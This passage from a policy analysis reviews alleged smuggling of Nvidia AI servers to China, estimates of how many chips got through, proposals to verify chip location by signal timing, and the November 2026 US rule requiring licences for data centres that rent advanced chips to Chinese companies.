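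The Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The US Attorney in Manhattan, Jamie McDonald, also said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. If true, both allegations make the case more serious, but neither shows that anyone used the servers for weapons. "Ties" could mean anything from a research contract to direct control, and the owner of a missile supplier could also supply servers to civilian customers.

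The size of Megaspeed's alleged share is uncertain. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the December charges at more than 1,000 servers, while Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, applies the much larger March figure of $2.5 billion to the case. The two figures probably measure different things. At $300,000 each, 1,000 servers would be worth $300 million, while $2.5 billion was the value of all Company-1's purchases. Company-1 and Megaspeed are both in Southeast Asia, but that does not establish that they are the same company.

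Megaspeed isn't a defendant, so it can't be convicted in this case. The indictment names it in an allegation about the people who bought for it. Prosecutors could prove that Shao and Liaw diverted servers without proving what every Megaspeed executive knew.

### The earlier Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years by the time of the December charges. According to the government's chronology in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Oreskovic reports that Singapore's authorities also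 detained a former Megaspeed executive, which shows that they suspected wrongdoing but not that they proved it.

Commerce was already looking into Megaspeed when, prosecutors say, $510 million worth of servers went to China through Company-1 in the spring of 2025. That doesn't mean officials could have stopped those shipments, because the known inquiry concerned Megaspeed and the buyer on paper was Company-1. But it shows how slowly an investigation can move compared with the goods, since that spring's shipments had already left by the time agents visited Singapore.

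Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted investigators, and whether officials had halted the inquiry or handed it to the Justice Department. They wanted documents and answers by 1 December. The Justice and Commerce departments' chronology describes a transfer, and the new indictment a week after the deadline makes it hard to argue that the investigation was dropped. The indictment doesn't show whether anyone at Nvidia tried to influence the investigation.

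### Nvidia's answers to Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear at a House session on 1 December and testified to the Senate Banking Committee that week. According to Oreskovic, he said under oath that Nvidia found diversion difficult to control because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer".

In the route described in the March indictment, Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, which sold servers to Company-1, which allegedly passed them to buyers in China. Nvidia had no direct contract with the final buyers, and Super Micro had a better opportunity than Nvidia to inspect what Company-1 received.

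Megaspeed is a harder case for Nvidia, because the company knew enough about it to put it on a no-sell list. According to a Fortune report that Oreskovic links to, Huang said Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes. This was a sensible reason, since a sealed box could hold a real server, a dummy or nothing, and a customer that has the goods normally has little to lose by opening it. But a no-sell list applies to a name, so if prosecutors are right that Shao ordered servers for Megaspeed through other companies, Nvidia couldn't have used the list to catch those orders unless someone discovered who was behind them.

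Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and testified that it continued after Nvidia blacklisted the company. The relationship gives senators good reason to ask what he knew and to want his answers corroborated. It isn't evidence that he knew about smuggling, and prosecutors haven't accused him or Nvidia of taking part in any.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would appoint a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. Prosecutors say that compliance staff at Super Micro noticed something was wrong and stopped shipments, but a co-founder helped get the holds lifted. The board's involvement matters more than the officer's title, because an officer who reports only to the chief executive could face the same problem. Access to the board would help if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive, although the Super Micro executive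 accused of undermining the checks was also on the board.

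## Other smuggling cases and estimates of how many chips get through

The Super Micro case is the largest of several chip-smuggling prosecutions. The table compares the other main cases. Its entries are prosecutors' allegations, except for the guilty pleas and the sentence.

| Case | Chips | Value | Method | How it came to light | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | H100 and H200 | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | Straw buyers, an invented brand, false customs descriptions | A warehouse operator's information, then an undercover agent | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others deny the charges |
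| Tampa | 400 A100s exported; H100s and H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | A property company as buyer, shipment through Malaysia and Thailand | Not disclosed; agents stopped two shipments | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | About 1,600, mostly H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | Goods declared for Singapore or Malaysia | Failed delivery check, payment records, seized phones | Two arrests in August 2025; probably one prison sentence in June 2026 |
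| Los Angeles (Lui) | Servers with American AI chips | Over $300 million | False paperwork, shipment through Malaysia | Not disclosed | Arrest in October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers with B300s, of which 74 reached Chinese buyers | $21.2 million in proceeds | An approved buyer resold the servers | Not disclosed; searches in May 2026 | Nine people charged, one suspect at large |

### The Houston case and its invented brand

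Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Over $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for them.

Far fewer chips may have arrived than that figure suggests. The Wire China reports that Hsu ordered 2,400 chips through Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

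*Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, alleges that Fanyue Gong, a Brooklyn businessman, hired workers he called "engineers", supposedly to test the goods, and that they relabelled the chips in New Jersey warehouses. They replaced Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently a company that doesn't exist. The export forms described the chips as adapters or controllers. One worker told agents he had relabelled goods four or five times and suspected that "it was not a good thing".

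Investigators were already looking into the network when a logistics company's representative told them on 10 May 2025 about pallets in one of the warehouses. An undercover agent watched the relabelling on 12 May, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. Someone who sees boxes before and after relabelling can identify a shipment that might get past a customs officer who reads only the paperwork.

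Gong and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, have pleaded not guilty. President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China gave their defence an unusual argument. He announced it on the day the US attorney in Houston presented the case to the press. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* quotes a complaint that the government was "sending mixed messages" about how much the controls matter. The new policy could make a jury less willing to believe that earlier unlicensed exports endangered the country, though it doesn't make those exports legal.

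Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House communications about China policy. In June 2026 he reversed himself and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Both rulings concerned disclosure to the defence rather than the evidence allowed at trial. EconoTimes mentions a decision "excluding key evidence" in one of five American chip cases, without naming the case or the evidence. This may loosely describe the dispute in Hoyt's Houston case, but no published account confirms it.

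### Tampa and Los Angeles

In the Tampa case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never handled a property deal. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that Janford's owners bought chips from an Alabama electronics company and sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s. A seller who looked up Janford's business would have had an obvious reason to question the order, but the Alabama company's owner is also among the accused.

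ALX Solutions, the company in the first Los Angeles case, used less obvious paperwork. Its owners, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, declared more than 20 shipments for freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, where exports didn't need licences at the time. The complaint, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), alleges that ALX received nothing from these supposed customers but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Agents also found messages on the owners' phones about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade the controls.

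In a simpler check in the same case, Reuters reported, a US export control officer in Singapore tried to trace a $28.4 million order and could neither confirm that it had arrived nor find the customer at its stated address.

The Justice Department charged both owners under the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The penalty seems to have been far lower. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. This is probably the same case, since the same prosecutors' office brought it.

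In a second, much bigger Los Angeles case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a local technology company, on 1 October 2026. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and that $176 million moved by wire. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) said that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". In its summary of the charges, the department says only that the servers went to China. This weaker claim is the one to rely on until prosecutors identify the buyers.

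### The approved buyer in Taiwan

The Keelung case is the most worrying for Nvidia, because the alleged smugglers went through its approval process. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), buyers of B300 servers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the final user and promise not to resell. Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers.

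A sales company called Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist by unknown means and ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a data centre run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site had too little electricity and bandwidth to run the servers. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly told the company that the required checks were complete, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

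Of the 74 servers that prosecutors say Flying Tiger resold to Chinese buyers, 50 went through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. They had found 50 servers in May 2026, when the coast guard searched 12 homes and offices (Focus Taiwan, *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, 2026).

The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the accused include one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro. Eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and a ninth is accused of helping to siphon money from a distributor. The court must therefore decide whether the defendants deceived the companies involved, and it may never rule on American export law. Requiring a site inspection was sound, and a check of the building's power supply should have stopped the order. Prosecutors say the inspection failed because the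 person reporting the result was part of the scheme.

### Why adding up the cases doesn't give a total

Dennis adds up four American cases and gets roughly $974 million. The sum combines different quantities: $510 million of Super Micro servers said to have reached China, $300 million of servers that Lui allegedly smuggled, $160 million of chips that Hsu's group exported or tried to export, and $3.89 million in payments to the Tampa group. Replacing the $510 million with the value of everything the front company in the Super Micro case bought would bring the total to nearly $3 billion.

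Prosecutors can count only the smuggling they find, and better bookkeeping wouldn't solve that main problem. They catch smugglers who used a warehouse whose staff talked, left messages on a phone or gave an address that an officer happened to visit. Schemes without such mistakes go uncounted. Cases also surface late. The Tampa group's first chips left more than a year before the arrests, so a year with few prosecutions may follow a year of heavy smuggling. A sudden rise in prosecutions could result from more smuggling or just from more investigators.

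### The estimates

Researchers have tried to get around this by looking at smuggled chips offered for sale. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

CNAS (2025) drew part of its evidence from Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. It calculated that the sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and two of them may advertise the same chips. Journalists had better evidence for some large deals. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites The Information's 2024 interviews with participants in eight smuggling networks, who provided evidence of H100 transactions worth more than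 $100 million.

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026. Its median for all computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses, is based on each chip's 8-bit speed relative to an H100, so a B200 counts as more than two H100s.

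### How Epoch's range gets so wide

Epoch combines two estimates. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, and two cases, Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for nearly 90% of that total.

Megaspeed's share of the estimate is the number of chips it imported minus the number found at its sites. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia's staff found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips could be in China, in a warehouse nobody visited or with an ordinary customer, so Epoch allows for the possibility that none reached China. It also discounts all the allegations somewhat because most are unproven.

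Next comes the assumption that matters most, the share of diversion that anyone detects. Epoch's median is 25%, and its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%. The formula is simple:

total smuggled = detected chips that reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch's median for this half of the work is about 530,000, so the discounted number of detected chips must be around 130,000. With that number held fixed, the detection rate alone produces these totals:

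- at 80%, about 160,000;
- at 25%, about 520,000;
- at 10%, 1.3 million.

The same evidence thus supports estimates that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch chose the detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. The comparisons are reasonable, since one discovery often exposes years of earlier dealings, but they aren't measurements of chip smuggling. A footnote also gives the range as 10% to 60%, which would raise the lowest of the three totals to about 220,000.

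For the other estimate, Epoch multiplies the number of vendors in China (38 to 150 for 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The lowest figures give about 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million. Epoch runs thousands of simulations with random values within these ranges, so two extreme values rarely occur together, and then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

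Averaging the two estimates narrows the final range. That is justified if their errors are independent, but some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than Epoch's range implies.

The agreement between different groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's median was 452,000, well within Epoch's range, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

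Even so, it seems very likely that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. The lower end of Epoch's range is close to the total alleged in public, and the true figure would be far below that only if a high share of smuggling had been detected and several of the allegations were false. The upper end is much less certain. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

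### What BIS has to work with

BIS, which enforces the export controls, is a small bureau. Congress gave it about $191 million in fiscal 2024 and about $235 million in fiscal 2026 to cover licensing, rule-making and enforcement for every controlled product, including machine tools and night-vision equipment. The front company in the Super Micro case bought servers worth about ten times the fiscal 2026 amount.

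BIS handled nearly 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023. It also carried out a record of about 1,500 end-use checks, which are visits like the one in the Super Micro case. It has posted only about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2024, just one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region that most of the alleged smuggling routes pass through.

More licence reviewers wouldn't have caught the smugglers in these cases, since none of the smugglers applied for a licence, but more officers abroad might have. The Singapore officer's failed search for ALX's customer took little effort and produced strong evidence. But an officer who finds the right building still has to work out what is in the boxes, and Allen testified that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. The licence requirement that BIS announced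 in November for chips going to several transit countries will give the agency more paperwork to check and more applications to process with the same staff.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

The main proposed remedy is to use the chip itself to verify its location. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre and is fairly easy to fake, but location checks based on timing are harder to cheat.

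A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because nothing travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* can't exceed

*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Dividing by two accounts for the return journey.

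If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Any answer within about 13 milliseconds rules Hainan out. In practice, the signal travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is probably within 1,000 kilometres.

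A smuggler can't remove the delay that distance causes. Routing the chip's traffic through a computer in Singapore doesn't help, because the random number still has to travel to China and back. But a late answer proves very little, since a congested network can delay the reply from a chip that never moved.

The method works less well where the permitted country is close to China. Parts of the Chinese coast are only about 160 kilometres from Taipei, so a chip would have to answer a landmark in Taipei within about one millisecond to show that it was not in China. A chip in the same city could do this, but there would be little time left for the network equipment and the signature. For the Keelung servers, investigators would have needed a landmark very near the data centre.

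### What it would miss

A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a location check. The seller would have to decide whether it was stolen, is broken, or belongs to a customer that keeps its network isolated, such as a bank or a defence contractor. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could respond from anywhere. A chip that stays in Malaysia would pass every check even if a company in Beijing were using it over the internet.

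Location checks also happen after delivery, so they wouldn't have stopped the Houston pallets from leaving New Jersey. But the SANDKYAN labels wouldn't have defeated the checks, because the signature comes from the chip, not the box. The checks would have helped most in the Super Micro case, because the dummy servers couldn't have produced a signature.

### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

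Nvidia has fought proposals to build controls into its hardware. The Decoder's report on the Los Angeles arrests in August 2025 also covered the company's rejection of "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that any such mechanism would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit and would destroy trust in American technology. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, since Chinese regulators were already questioning the H20's security.

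Security is a strong argument against a remote off switch, since an attacker who gained control of it could disable chips used by hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. It is a weaker argument against a location check, which sends back a signature and can't stop the chip from working. A compulsory check would still add code that could contain flaws, and foreign customers might not believe that it reported only location.

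In December 2025 Nvidia undercut any claim that the idea is impractical when it said it had built software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips. Reuters reported that the software could estimate location partly from response times. Honest operators may find this useful, but the software is optional and a smuggler would not install it.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. Companies would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Because its main requirement applies before export, it would do little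 to locate chips that smugglers have already moved.

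## Renting controlled chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't get a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent time on them abroad legally instead of smuggling them in. Its engineers sent data and code to a foreign data centre, trained the model there, and retrieved it, so no chip entered China.

### Rentals in Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan

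One of the best-documented rentals is in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 server racks containing about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. The chips were for a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, to use remotely. INF Tech would have needed a licence to buy them itself, in China or anywhere else.

The same newspaper had reported another case that June. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives, with 4.8 petabytes of training data in total. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. It signed the deal through a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent.

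In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a much bigger deal that gave Tencent access to many of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips that Datasection, a Japanese company, was acquiring. All three accounts are press reports that rely partly on unnamed sources, and no court has tested them. But the companies had reason to think these deals were lawful, so the evidence is less patchy than it is for smuggling.

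### Why renting was not an export

US export rules apply to items, so a server shipped from Taiwan to Jakarta may need a licence. A company in Shanghai that rents the server receives only the results of calculations, which may be the weights of a model the company designed itself.

In 2009, in the first of its three opinions on cloud computing, BIS wrote that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter of whatever its customer produces with it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that the opinions answered specific questions from cloud providers and that BIS did not intend them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. US controls did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries to which it couldn't have shipped the chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final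 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In May 2025 BIS warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Since 2023 a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia had needed a licence to buy controlled chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without one.

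Exporters became unsure whether the ban on buying still applied after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that it did, because the ban was older than the rule. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers interviewed by Liu (2026) in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* saw it as more of a clarification than a new curb. The guidance also said that "bona fide operators" of data centres didn't have to stop using chips they already had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS hadn't defined the phrase.

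### The licence requirement for data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later, before the public had a chance to comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the bureau seems to have wanted some distance from it. The title says "Super Intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term for AI.

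Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is there. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering those in embargoed countries, but it applies equally to one in Osaka. A data centre in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule, because selling a chip within the United States isn't an export.

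The licence is for moving the chip, and the tenant matters because of what the chip will be used for. BIS has not declared that renting is an export. This approach is easy to apply to new chips, but for chips already abroad BIS relies on in-country transfers, which its regulations define to include a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. If a data centre in Johor starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, its chips have a new end use, and the operator needs a licence even though nobody has moved them.

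### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for individual chips, added up across the chips. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 chips

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a tenant could use 333 of them. All three of the reported rentals appear to be above the limit. INF Tech's racks come to nearly seven times the threshold, and if the 300 servers in Malaysia held H100s, they come to about three times.

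At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights. They could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's (about 3 × 10^24 operations) in about four months. The limit rules out training a leading model of 2026 at a single rented site, but it allows serious research and serving a finished model to many users.

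TPP also measures speed, not total computing. A tenant that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would be over the limit, but one that rented 700 for three years would be under it, even though it could do more than 100 times as much computing.

An obvious way to get round the limit is to spread the work across several data centres. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, and Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That should cover an operator who splits one cluster between two buildings, but probably not a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated providers. Slow connections between the five sites would make it hard to train one very large model, but the company could run five separate experiments or serve customers from all five sites.

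### Recommender systems and ownership

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should leave a good deal of ordinary business unaffected, since companies such as ByteDance make much of their money from recommendations.

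It is also the hardest part of the rule to police, because the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day. Anyone checking a tenant's claim would have to know what software is running, which they can't tell from the hardware or the contract. Companies now build recommenders with the same techniques as language models, so the two kinds of software have become more alike.

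The ownership test is easier to apply but still difficult. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China or the other listed places. The hard-drive case shows why BIS wants them to look beyond the customer named on the contract. The Malaysian company had local directors and an offshore immediate parent, so only someone who traced its ownership to the top would have found a Chinese company.

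A seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoided the facts. But a start-up with no parent company in China, whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore, may fall outside the licence requirement even if most of its engineers still work in Beijing.

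### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 2,000 H100s, which it bought legally in 2024. Since 2025 it has rented 1,000 of them to a Singapore company that trains language models. The Singapore company's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou.

The tenant counts as Chinese because of its parent. It has access to 1,000 × 15,824 = 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold, and training language models isn't exempt. Because the service began before the rule, the operator has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if it wants to continue.

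If it doesn't get one, the rule's only stated penalty is that it may "face future export restrictions". This is vague but probably effective, since a data centre that can't buy new chips will lose its customers within a few years. The operator could also cut the tenant back to 758 chips, just below the limit. It would be wise to count any other Chinese tenants' chips too, because the threshold is for aggregate performance.

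If the operator wants to buy 500 B200s, it needs a licence whoever its tenants are, because BIS now requires one for Malaysia and four other countries. If the new chips will also serve the Hangzhou company, the seller must also comply with the data-centre rule. An American company that owned the same building wouldn't need the licence for Malaysia, but it would still need one under the data-centre rule if it rented 1,000 H100s to the Hangzhou company.

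According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the January policy of considering H200 sales case by case applied only to buyers inside China and Macau. BIS still presumed that it would refuse applications from Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A company based in Hangzhou would therefore have a fair chance of approval if it applied to install H200s in Hangzhou or rent them in Johor, but would probably be refused if it applied to own them in Johor. Gibson Dunn found no explanation for the difference. If the concern is how the company uses the computing power, it is hard to see why chips should be easier to license in Hangzhou, where American officials are least able to inspect them.

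### Licences for five more countries

The requirement that affects the operator in Johor applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower standing under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

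Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption makes some sense as a security measure, because US courts and officials can reach an American parent far more easily than a private company in Jakarta. It also gives the big American cloud companies a commercial advantage, since they can expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence while their Malaysian competitors have to apply.

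Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries. Public cases supply some of it. Alleged smuggling routes ran through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but the main prosecutions don't mention Brazil. Officials may have had unpublished intelligence or been thinking of TikTok's plans for a very large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará. Japan and Taiwan also appear in the smuggling cases but are not on the list, so diplomacy probably played a part.

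A licence requirement would have made some of the alleged schemes harder. Under the new rule, ALX Solutions in Los Angeles would have had to name an end user and wait for a decision before shipping to Singapore or Malaysia. But Super Micro's alleged front company was willing to forge leases and stage fake servers, so it might have lied on a licence application too.

### Foundries and chip packagers

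A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry (a chip factory) make it. In 2024 analysts found a processor die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips. Another Chinese designer, Sophgo, had apparently ordered the die, but it denied dealing with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 by presuming that any advanced logic chip exported by a foundry or packaging company is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. An April 2026 rule lists three ways to rebut this presumption, which depend on BIS having approved the designer or the packaging company, or on the designer being "authorized" under set criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

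Critics thought abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule had opened a gap in this system. A July letter to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), said one loophole was still open and cited reporting that high-end chips might be reaching Beijing through it. Kessler had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would be illegal anyway. He may be right, but the presumption exists because a foundry often can't tell that its customer is a front.

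The November rule removes some of the ways that designers BIS has neither approved nor authorised can overcome the presumption. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, and the restrictions cover places that need a licence for AI chips. These places now appear to include the five new countries, so a genuine start-up in Singapore designing an advanced phone chip may have more trouble getting it made.

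### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach. The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in December 2025. That bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026, and neither version appears to have become law by early December.

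The Act would let BIS require licences for remote access, as it can for exports, reexports and transfers. BIS would no longer need to find a shipment or a change of use. It could require a licence for a Chinese company's remote use of chips in Virginia, which the November rule doesn't seem to cover. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

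The House bill covers any item subject to the export regulations, not just chips, so BIS could also write rules for hosted software, possibly including AI models. The Senate version is more specific about the danger, naming the training of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking or abusive surveillance. Under either bill, BIS would still have to decide which items, users and countries to cover.

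McCormick, arguing for the bill, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners trained models on American chips remotely. Data centres could quote that statement to challenge the November rule. BIS has a good answer for new shipments, because it has long controlled exports according to how the buyer will use them. Its position is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago without restrictions and has since signed a new tenant.

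BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are even more doubtful. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". BIS could argue that the older rules covered chips exported *for* a Chinese company, and that an operator who buys chips to fill one Chinese customer's order has bought them for that customer. But an operator accused of breaking the law in 2025 could point to BIS's opinions and to its promise in May 2026 that bona fide operators needn't stop.

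### Reactions to the rule

In a joint statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two Singapore ministries said they were talking to affected companies and to US officials, including about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their Singapore links to get round other countries' export controls. They neither accepted nor disputed the American claim about diversion risk. Malaysia had already started requiring permits in July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country, but these don't affect Chinese tenants using chips that stay in Malaysia.

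Law firms advising the industry focused on the threshold. Morrison Foerster urged companies to comment on the 12 million figure and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also suggested that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separate clusters would make compliance easier to check but would leave expensive chips idle whenever demand from one group of customers fell.

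Supporters of tighter control had wanted something like this for years. When the House passed its bill, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that American chips in data centres outside China were fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to limit China's use of offshore data centres. By that account, the Trump administration took 18 months to replace a restriction it had dropped, during which INF Tech and Tencent got access to their chips.

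There is also a case for allowing some rentals. A provider can cut off a customer's access overnight, but it can't recall a chip that has been shipped to China. Rental income also goes to companies outside China, and a Chinese developer that can't rent foreign chips has more reason to help Huawei improve its own. But the customer keeps any model it has finished training, so cutting off access would come too late to undo the most important use.

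### Seeing who uses a rented chip

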